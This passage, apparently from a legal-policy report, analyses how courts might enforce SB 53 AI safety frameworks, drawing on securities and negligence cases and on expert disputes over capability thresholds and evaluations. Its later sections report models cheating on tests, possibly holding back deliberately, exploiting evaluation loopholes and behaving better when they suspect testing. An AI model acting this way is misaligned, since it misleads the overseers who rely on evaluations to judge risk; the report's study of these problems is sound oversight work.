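| **What proves breach** | Numeric limits: usually the polluter's own report. Narrative limits: proof of the banned act or condition | A missing or inadequate plan, or proof that the polluter did not follow it | Dates and records for promised acts; internal files and expert evidence for thresholds and safeguards |

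## How have courts judged companies by their own written policies?

A polluter that writes its own stormwater plan must still meet an outside standard, but courts have also heard cases about documents that were entirely the company's own. Investors and regulators have sued companies for misdescribing their safety or compliance practices, and injured people have used company manuals as evidence of negligence. None of these plaintiffs could rely on a law like SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own document. Their cases show how judges compare a company's words with its conduct, and what a direct duty to comply adds.

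### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its main product. Thousands of customers had installed the updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

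The case centred on a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which told customers that the company gave employees access only to the systems they needed, enforced complex passwords, monitored its network, and followed recognised methods for secure software development and cybersecurity. The SEC compared these claims with internal records and alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees far more access than they needed, and that Brown had criticised this in his own presentations. An engineer had warned in 2018 that an intruder could exploit the remote-access system and do almost anything before the company noticed. An outside researcher had found one of the company's passwords, "solarwinds123", exposed online.

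In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue. He found that if the SEC's allegations were true, the statement's claims about access and passwords were false. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but it could also mislead investors, who could read it on the company's website. Engelmayer dismissed the claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases, in which SolarWinds had praised its commitment to security in general terms. He also found that the company had warned investors adequately about cyberattacks, and he refused to judge its first announcements about the attack with hindsight.

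One of the dismissed claims closely resembles a dispute over a safety framework. SolarWinds had a written plan for rating security incidents and reporting serious ones to senior managers. The SEC alleged that staff had rated two earlier incidents too low, and argued that this showed the company's controls for deciding what to disclose were defective. Engelmayer held that two mistakes in applying a plan don't show that the plan is defective. Securities law required SolarWinds to maintain adequate controls, but not to apply them perfectly. An AI developer that put the same plan in its framework and made the same two mistakes would probably have violated SB 53.

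Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, but SolarWinds later contested them. When it asked for summary judgment in April 2025, the company asserted that the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", as quoted in MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). This was the defendant's description of the evidence, and the SEC opposed the motion in June, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025). But it suggests that a trial would have been about whether exceptions to the policies made the company's statements false. If a company says that it enforces complex passwords and nearly always does, a judge might find the statement true despite an exception that would breach a duty to enforce them every time.

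No judge decided that point. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025, less than three weeks before the hearing on the motion (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach*, 2025). On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't sue again over the same conduct. The agency said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and was not necessarily taking a position on any other case (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, SEC, 2025). Neither side made an admission in the agreement they filed (*Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases*, SEC, 2025). The withdrawal is therefore little evidence of whether the Security Statement was false, and other judges can still use Engelmayer's reasoning.

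The SEC would also have had to prove that the defendants at least negligently deceived investors. This was difficult because, as Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out, Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and SolarWinds had published it almost a year before selling shares to the public. A state attorney general enforcing SB 53 would mostly avoid this difficulty, because the law's ban on false statements is not limited to statements that affect investors.

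SolarWinds' lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), objected that the SEC had sifted through technical staff's everyday messages and treated discussions of risk "as if they were admissions of fraud". AI developers are likely to raise the same objection. The firm was defending its client, but the concern is reasonable. Safety researchers who expect their warnings to be quoted in a lawsuit may stop writing them down, and an AI developer's safety process depends on those warnings. A judge could reduce this danger by giving one engineer's complaint less weight than a formal assessment that reached the people responsible for the public statement.

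### BP's claims about its safety system

BP's dispute with its investors is closer to the subject of a safety framework because it concerned a system for preventing catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 170. BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. As Ellison (2012) recounts in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, the panel found that BP had not made process safety, the prevention of disasters such as explosions and large leaks, a core value. The panel recommended an integrated system for managing these risks at BP's American refineries. BP promised more, announcing an Operating Management System for its business units worldwide.

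In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from a contractor, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. Investors alleged that BP had described its safety management system as covering all its operations when it did not apply to rigs that contractors owned. In early 2010, six of the seven wells that BP was working on in the Gulf involved contractors' rigs.

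Judge Keith Ellison examined 13 statements about where BP's system applied in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (Ellison, 2013). BP argued that the statements were accurate because contractors had to adopt its standards or show that their own were equivalent, and BP would fill any gaps. Ellison accepted that the system did not ignore contractors, but he thought that reviewing a contractor's own system could plausibly be worse than applying the "single" framework that BP had advertised for "every" site. The investors had therefore made a plausible case that nine of the statements were misleading.

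The judge found the other four statements too general, though the distinction is not always easy to see. In one of them, from 2008, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said the company had begun to implement the system "across all of BP's operations". A year later Hayward wrote that the system governed how "every BP project, site, operation and facility" was managed, and the judge found that specific enough. The later statement describes a system in force, while the earlier one describes only a beginning, but "all" is as broad as "every". A judge might therefore find an AI developer's claim to test "all" its models specific enough too.

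The class action ended without a verdict on these statements, because the investors could not find an acceptable way to calculate their losses. Their expert started with the fall in BP's share price after the explosion, subtracted the part due to risk the market already knew about, and calculated a maximum loss of $18.53 a share. But the investors alleged that BP had understated a risk, not that its statements had caused the explosion. Someone who would have bought the shares anyway at a slightly lower price lost much less because of the misstatement than someone who would not have bought them at all, and a court could not tell these investors apart without examining each one's choices. In *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2014), Judge Ellison refused to let them sue as a class, and an appeals court affirmed.

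Ellison did certify a class of investors who bought shares after the explosion and said BP had understated the size of the spill. BP had publicly estimated 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, while the investors alleged that some of its internal estimates were in the tens of thousands. In 2016 Ellison excluded most of the share-price falls they relied on, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, an account by consultants who supported BP's expert witnesses. BP then settled with this class for $175 million, as it announced in *Deepwater Horizon* (BP, 2016).

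An investor who sued a developer for understating a catastrophic risk would face the same problem as BP's shareholders in calculating losses, even if the developer had plainly broken its framework. California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 for a false statement or a breach of the framework without calculating any investor's loss.

### Statements too vague to be false

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund claimed that HP had misled investors by publishing and praising its code of conduct. HP had promoted the code after a 2006 scandal in which investigators working for the company spied on directors and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, also praised the code. He resigned in 2010 after HP found that he had broken it, including by submitting inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell. The Ninth Circuit rejected the fund's claim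 because a code of conduct expresses what a company wants its people to do and does not guarantee that they are doing it. The court reasoned that otherwise any breach of a code could become securities fraud. It also gave weight to federal rules that require listed companies to disclose whether they have such a code.

A developer could make a similar argument about its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to publish. A framework consists mostly of promises, and a promise isn't a false statement merely because the company later breaks it. The plaintiff usually has to show that the company never meant to keep it. HP's argument would therefore help a developer accused of lying in its framework, but it wouldn't help one accused of failing to comply, because SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks.

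The Second Circuit reached a similar result to the HP case in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Officials had repeatedly notified Cigna of violations, and in 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The court found Cigna's statements too generic for investors to rely on, partly because the company had also warned that the rules were complicated and changing.

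Five years earlier, in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the same court let investors sue a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams, but had allegedly failed to disclose that these measures were not preventing serious pollution. Even if every detail was accurate, a reader would have concluded that the measures were working reasonably well.

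An earlier BP case in the Ninth Circuit, about oil leaks from pipelines in Alaska, involved both kinds of statement. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* reports that the court rejected the claim over the chief executive's boast of "world class corrosion monitoring and leak detection systems". The court let investors sue over more specific statements about the pipelines, and over a statement in a BP annual report that management believed the company was complying with environmental law in all important respects.

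The test in these cases is whether a reasonable reader would take the statement as a fact about what the company does, definite enough to compare with its records. A statement is more likely to pass if it includes a specific procedure, a frequency, or a claim that the practice applies everywhere. Words like "committed" and "strive" make it less likely to pass, as do warnings that the company may fall short. Cigna was safer than JinkoSolar partly because it had told investors less, which is a slightly perverse result.

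### Two sentences about a safety framework

Suppose a developer writes, "Before each model release this year, our safety committee reviewed the results of every evaluation our framework requires," but it released a model in March after skipping one of those evaluations. The sentence describes completed acts, and the committee's minutes and the test records could show that it is false. It is specific enough to support a claim under the SolarWinds and BP rulings. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the error was material, meaning important enough to matter to the audience. SB 53 does not specify which audience. Securities law uses the standard of a reasonable investor, but a court applying SB 53 would more sensibly consider the public and the officials the act is meant to inform.

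If the developer had written only "We take safety seriously and are committed to following our framework," one missing evaluation would probably not make that statement false, because a company can be committed to a rule and still break it, as HP argued about its code. The attorney general would need something stronger, such as evidence that managers had already decided to ignore the framework when they approved the statement.

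In both cases, the missing evaluation itself breaches SB 53's separate duty to comply.

### What the developer reasonably believed

OpenAI responded to the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying it was "confident in our compliance", which falls between these two sentences. The statement has a definite subject, compliance with SB 53, but expresses an opinion. The Supreme Court addressed such statements in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable listener would expect. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having consulted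 a lawyer.

SB 53's good-faith exception, which applies to statements of fact as well as opinion, leads to a similar inquiry. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the misalignment clause, OpenAI could still defend its public statement by showing that it honestly and reasonably believed its own reading at the time. The parties would then argue less about what the clause means and more about who at OpenAI had considered it, what test results they had seen, and whether anyone had warned them they were wrong.

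Hayward made a defence of this kind in the BP case. He knew the company treated contractors' rigs differently, but his lawyers argued that he believed his description was fair. It matched what his staff had told him, including a 2007 report to his committee that the system "will apply to all operations". Ellison let this part of the case continue, but he saw "serious flaws" in the investors' evidence about Hayward's state of mind and warned that they might lose on it later. Because this was a securities fraud case, the investors had to prove that Hayward intended to deceive them or was severely reckless. SB 53's exception requires a developer's statement to be reasonable as well as honest, so an executive in Hayward's position would have to explain why it was reasonable to write "every" while knowing about a large exclusion.

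The developer would probably have to prove this. SB 53 does not assign the burden of proof, but California courts normally place it on the party that relies on an exception. Strong evidence for the developer would include a dated memo setting out its interpretation, written before the statement by someone who knew the test results, while an unanswered warning from the safety team would count strongly against it. If the developer says it relied on its lawyers, it will generally have to disclose their advice, which it could otherwise keep confidential. New evidence can also make a once-reasonable belief unreasonable, so a company that keeps repeating an old assurance after such evidence arrives takes a growing risk.

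OpenAI's reading of the misalignment clause is weak but arguable, so OpenAI would have a better chance of defending its statement than its compliance. When the clause is clear and a record is missing, a prosecutor should therefore rely mainly on the duty to comply. A false-statement claim is more useful when the framework promises little but the company has made specific assurances elsewhere.

### Company rules in negligence cases

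Someone who suffers harm can also sue a developer for negligence, by arguing that it failed to take reasonable care. The classic American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a storm sank coal barges being towed by two tugs. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led a prudent captain to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because radios were cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

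*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. If judges ask what is reasonable and not just what is common, a plaintiff could cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework even though no law compels a developer to follow it. This conclusion is plausible, but the case supports only part of it. Hand's ruling prevents a developer from excusing itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless, but doesn't establish that reasonable care requires every precaution in a voluntary document.

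In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court considered whether a company's own rules show what care the law requires of it. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store, and she introduced as evidence the company manuals that told employees how to deal with spills. The trial judge told jurors that a breach of these rules tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The state supreme court ordered a new trial because ordinary care is what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, whatever the defendant thinks. A company may choose rules stricter than the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage that by turning those rules into legal duties. The jury could still consider the manuals as evidence.

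California courts also admit such rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call collided with another car, whose driver died. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider the police department's guidance on safe driving, though the guidance did not settle what care required. A plaintiff could use a framework in the same way against an AI developer. If OpenAI had written that test environments need restricted network access, this would help show that it foresaw an escape and thought the precaution feasible. The plaintiff would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have taken the precaution and that it would have prevented the harm.

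Even this limited use leaves a careful company worse off in one respect, because its strict manual gives plaintiffs evidence they wouldn't have against a company with no manual. Kierans and colleagues answer that documentation also protects responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good governance records can substantially reduce a company's exposure to liability. That evidence comes from another industry, and records of good practice are most useful to a company that followed its rules. A better answer is that having no written policy gives limited protection, since the tugboat owner lost without having promised anyone a radio. The objection still applies under SB 53, because the largest developers must publish frameworks but can write weaker promises.

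SB 53 might also give a company's own rules more weight than they had in *Wright*. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if a defendant violated a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. Because breaking a framework violates SB 53, an injured plaintiff could argue that the presumption applies. The developer would answer that the legislature never chose the precaution in the framework and can't have meant to make it the standard of reasonable care for everyone. The developer could also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent company trying to obey the law would have done.

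No court appears to have decided whether the presumption applies to a framework. Hugging Face would have a further difficulty invoking the presumption over the July attack, because SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic harm and an intrusion that injured nobody may not be the kind of injury the legislature had in mind. The attorney general would not need the presumption to enforce the framework, because that claim does not depend on what ordinary care requires.

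## What would expert witnesses disagree about?

To enforce a framework, the attorney general may have to prove what a model could do, but does not have to prove carelessness. Even after a judge has settled what a threshold clause means, qualified people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic and METR disagreed in 2026 about the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's RSP. Under the July wording, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress runs twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in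 which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

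By early November Anthropic was telling investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from METR's newer data that Anthropic had already met it. These people mostly agreed about the words of the clause but differed over how to read uncertain measurements, as experts in a framework case would.

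### How hard the testers tried

A model's score depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the computing power available for each answer. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and Anthropic's 2024 lapses included weak elicitation. The attorney general's expert would say that the testers had understated the model's ability. The developer's expert would say that the testers had made a reasonable effort, and that nobody can prove that a method is the best possible.

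Computing power could be a particular source of disagreement. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says AI companies use something like 10,000 times more of it on their own models than the public can, though that figure is loose. If staff can use far more computing power on a task than an outside tester can, the tester's score may be much too low for a clause about internal use but about right for a clause about what customers could do.

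Outside testers often rely on information from the developer to supplement their own tests. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of tests. Its assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the evaluators of GPT-5 more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Under cross-examination, an evaluator in this position would have to admit that their opinion depended partly on the defendant's word.

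A model may also hold back deliberately. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely, but also found many cases of cheating. Experts could disagree about how to score those cases. Finding the answer key instead of solving the problem would count as a failure in a test of research skill but might count as a success in a test of hacking skill.

### Whether the test measures the ability in the clause

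Developers rely on proxy evaluations for abilities such as automating research or giving attackers "sufficient uplift". METR's best-known proxy is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also warn, in the second half of the paper's title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

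Models learn checkable tasks most easily because developers can train them with automatic feedback, so METR also tried tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a clause concerned automating research, the plaintiff's expert would cite the 27-hour figure, and the developer's expert would cite the models' failure to design useful evaluations.

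The developer's expert could also cite *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), which compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than the figure OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. The plaintiff's expert would object that Naam's benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a different index and cover different tasks. She could add that 80 per cent reliability is the wrong standard for an attacker who can keep trying. If a model succeeds one time in five and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success.

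Experts could dispute even the unit of measurement, the time horizon, which rates an AI system by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), tested the effect of errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either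 direction. Such an error is more damaging in court than in research, because whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on its horizon and not on the more reliable trend.

Uplift can be measured more directly, by having people do some tasks with AI and others without it and comparing the results. METR did this with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, choosing at random which tasks allowed AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer tools sped programmers up, but the method had become unreliable because some people declined to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. The raw data therefore probably understated the gain.

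### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. A model's score then shows that it has at least a certain level of ability, but gives little evidence of how far it exceeds that level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a framework set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model could have been far below it or well above it.

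In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. The evaluators still thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. They based this partly on earlier trends, the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Their judgment was sensible, but another expert could accept all the scores and still reject it.

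Harder tests are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. A large developer could pay for that, but an attorney general's expert might have neither the money nor the time before trial.

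Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so they were no longer informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees in the model's system card (February 2026). In the end, none of the 16 believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially given answers that suggested otherwise. Anthropic contacted all five, and they either explained that they had meant a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model.

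A plaintiff's expert would ask why Anthropic had gone back only to the people whose answers suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's expert could reply that checking made sense because some of those answers contradicted others from the same people. That expert would have more difficulty answering the evidence from METR's trial, in which programmers misjudged how much AI helped them. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, but did not say that the model had crossed the threshold.

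Anthropic had the same difficulty in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests some models before release. Its alignment evaluations check whether a model misbehaves when given the chance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some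 faster than the researchers had anticipated.

The attorney general's expert would say that good behaviour under these conditions proves little. METR's 2026 progress report supports this view, stating that models typically know when someone is testing them, can choose to behave better, and "in fact do so". The developer's expert would answer that a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. The expert would add that the model might have the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case the test would be a fair sample of its behaviour.

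To resolve this, the experts would need to know how often such suspicions arise in real use and whether the model behaves differently without them. The second question is hard to answer when suspicion is so common. At a rate of 96 per cent, only 20 of 500 test runs would be free of it. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, the true rate of misbehaviour in suspicion-free runs could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

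Either side could find a respectable witness on whether "honeypots", staged opportunities for an AI to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, nonprofits and universities, who disagreed on this question. A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly cite Anthropic's August Risk Report, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

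Test awareness matters most for promises about how a model will behave, such as OpenAI's promise of safeguards against misalignment. A capability threshold usually concerns what a model can do when it tries, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result only if it deliberately does badly, which can't be ruled out. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations and more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

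### One result under two clauses

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It estimates the current pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 3. One version of its framework requires extra safeguards if the threshold "is reached", while another requires them unless the developer shows that reaching it "can be ruled out". These clauses are invented, but the figures are close to those that Mowshowitz takes from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

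An expert could turn the interval into a probability by assuming that the logarithm of the pace follows a bell curve. A 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is (ln 3 − ln 1.3) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.21. The threshold, ln 2, is about 0.05 above the estimate, ln 1.9, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. That leaves roughly a 40 per cent chance that the pace had at least doubled. A statistician on the other side might object that a confidence interval describes how often a method's intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions, and gives no probability for a single case. This is correct, but a judge has to decide how likely a fact is, so the experts would have to offer a figure.

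Under the "is reached" clause, the attorney general would normally have to prove that the pace had more likely than not doubled, so a 40 per cent chance isn't enough. Her expert would argue that the estimate is too low, and could point out that Anthropic's rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent unreleased models, as Mowshowitz notes. The developer's expert would draw the trend line differently. In a pseudonymous comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) treats one Anthropic release as a single jump and gets a factor of 1.63 from METR's graph. No court would rely on an anonymous comment, but a qualified statistician could make the same argument. Even with METR's earlier figure of 1.97, the chance would be only about 47 per cent, so the attorney general would need other evidence, such as messages in which researchers said that the pace had doubled. She could also use tests from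 after the decision, because the clause applies if the pace had doubled, whether or not the developer knew.

The developer would probably have the burden of proof under the "can be ruled out" clause, because it would be relying on an exception. A 40 per cent chance is far from ruled out. The developer's better argument would be that no test can exclude a possibility completely, so a literal reading would require safeguards for every model. That is a fair point, and the court would have to decide how much doubt the clause tolerates, which frameworks rarely specify. If it chose 5 per cent, the developer would still lose with its own expert's figure of 1.63, which leaves a 17 per cent chance. The relevant evidence would be what the developer had when it decided, so later tests would matter less.

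The table applies both clauses to four possible estimates, assuming the same amount of uncertainty around each.

| Estimated pace | Chance that the pace had at least doubled | Safeguards if the threshold "is reached" | Safeguards unless it "can be ruled out", allowing 5 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.3 times** | 2 per cent | Not required | Not required |
| **1.63 times** | 17 per cent | Not required | Required |
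| **1.9 times** | 40 per cent | Not required | Required |
| **2.2 times** | 67 per cent | Required | Required |

If the estimate is between about 1.4 and 2, the outcome depends on the wording. The burden of proof matters more if the developer never ran the test, or if the judge finds the two experts equally convincing. In those situations, the attorney general would usually lose under "is reached", and the developer would lose under "can be ruled out".

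The calculation covers only uncertainty within the measurement. If the index measures the wrong thing, the true pace could lie well outside the interval, and the experts would again argue about proxies.

Developers have sometimes applied the stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. A company that did this under an "is reached" clause would have been taking a precaution, not admitting that its model had crossed the threshold.

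### Who could testify

Few people have tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and the same names keep appearing. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the study that scored 12 companies' frameworks and led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whom Newsroom America quotes on METR's latest results, was in the report's writing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI supplied reviewers for it. These links are normal in a small field, but a lawyer could use them to question almost any witness's independence.

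METR's staff would be obvious candidates for expert witnesses. They assessed risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), so they know the likely defendants well. They also depend on those companies for access. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

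METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and kept control of its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that the information could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations". A cross-examiner could suggest that an evaluator will be lenient to keep its access. METR has a good answer, since it published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold when the company said otherwise.

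Confidentiality could keep the best-informed witnesses from explaining their conclusions. METR (2025) had seen the internal evidence that Anthropic used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. Someone who has seen such evidence may have promised not to disclose it, so the experts who are free to speak are probably those who haven't seen it. A judge can order the developer to show the material to the plaintiff's expert under a duty of secrecy, but that expert would be seeing it for the first time, perhaps years after the event.

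Other potential witnesses have different drawbacks. The developer's own researchers know the model best, but they work for the company and often own shares in it. A witness from SaferAI or the Midas Project does not need a developer's goodwill, but the jury would hear about the group's campaigns or its earlier criticism of the defendant. University researchers may have fewer ties to developers but less experience with unreleased models. A witness's ties usually affect how much weight the testimony receives, while separate rules govern whether a court admits it.

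The experts might not be able to test the same model under the same conditions. By trial, the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model. A plaintiff's expert who uses the public version would face safety filters that the developer can switch off, so she might underestimate what the model can do. If she uses tools that appeared after the release, she might overestimate what it could do at the time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's unreleased models relied on records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to test them. Unless both experts can run a preserved copy with the tools and computing power available at release, part of their disagreement will be about which model they tested.

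## How well can judges and juries decide technical disputes?

The judge or juror who has to choose between these experts will probably never have run an evaluation. Whether a judge or a jury decides depends on which law the plaintiff uses, and this is unsettled for penalties under SB 53.

### Judge or jury

In federal court, a defendant facing civil penalties can usually have a jury, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Tull v. United States* (1987). The government had sued Tull, a property developer, for dumping fill on wetlands and sought almost $22.9 million. Tull admitted placing the fill without a permit but denied that the land was wetland. The trial judge refused him a jury, heard 15 days of evidence and imposed penalties. The Supreme Court held that a jury should have decided whether Tull broke the law, because eighteenth-century English courts treated a claim for a penalty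 as a claim for debt, which juries heard. The judge could still set the amount. The technical difficulty of the dispute did not affect the right to a jury, and the government conceded that the experts' disagreements had raised questions of fact.

According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Jury Finds Defendant in Violation of Clean Water Act 404*, a jury in western Pennsylvania found that a landowner had filled wetlands without a permit, in what was apparently the first such trial after *Tull*. But Henderson and Wong (2017) note that the rules on juries in environmental cases are often so unclear that the parties "simply agree to a bench trial", a trial by a judge alone.

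*Tull* rests on the Seventh Amendment, which does not bind state courts. The California Supreme Court reached the opposite result under the state constitution's own jury clause in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020). Prosecutors from four counties sought penalties under the UCL and the state's false advertising law from a debt-payment company that they accused of misleading borrowers about its fees and their likely savings. The court asked whether the "gist" of such a claim resembled the suits that juries heard in 1850 or suits in equity, in which judges alone granted flexible remedies such as injunctions. It decided that both statutes call for a judge's flexible discretion, so the company had no right to a jury even though it faced penalties.

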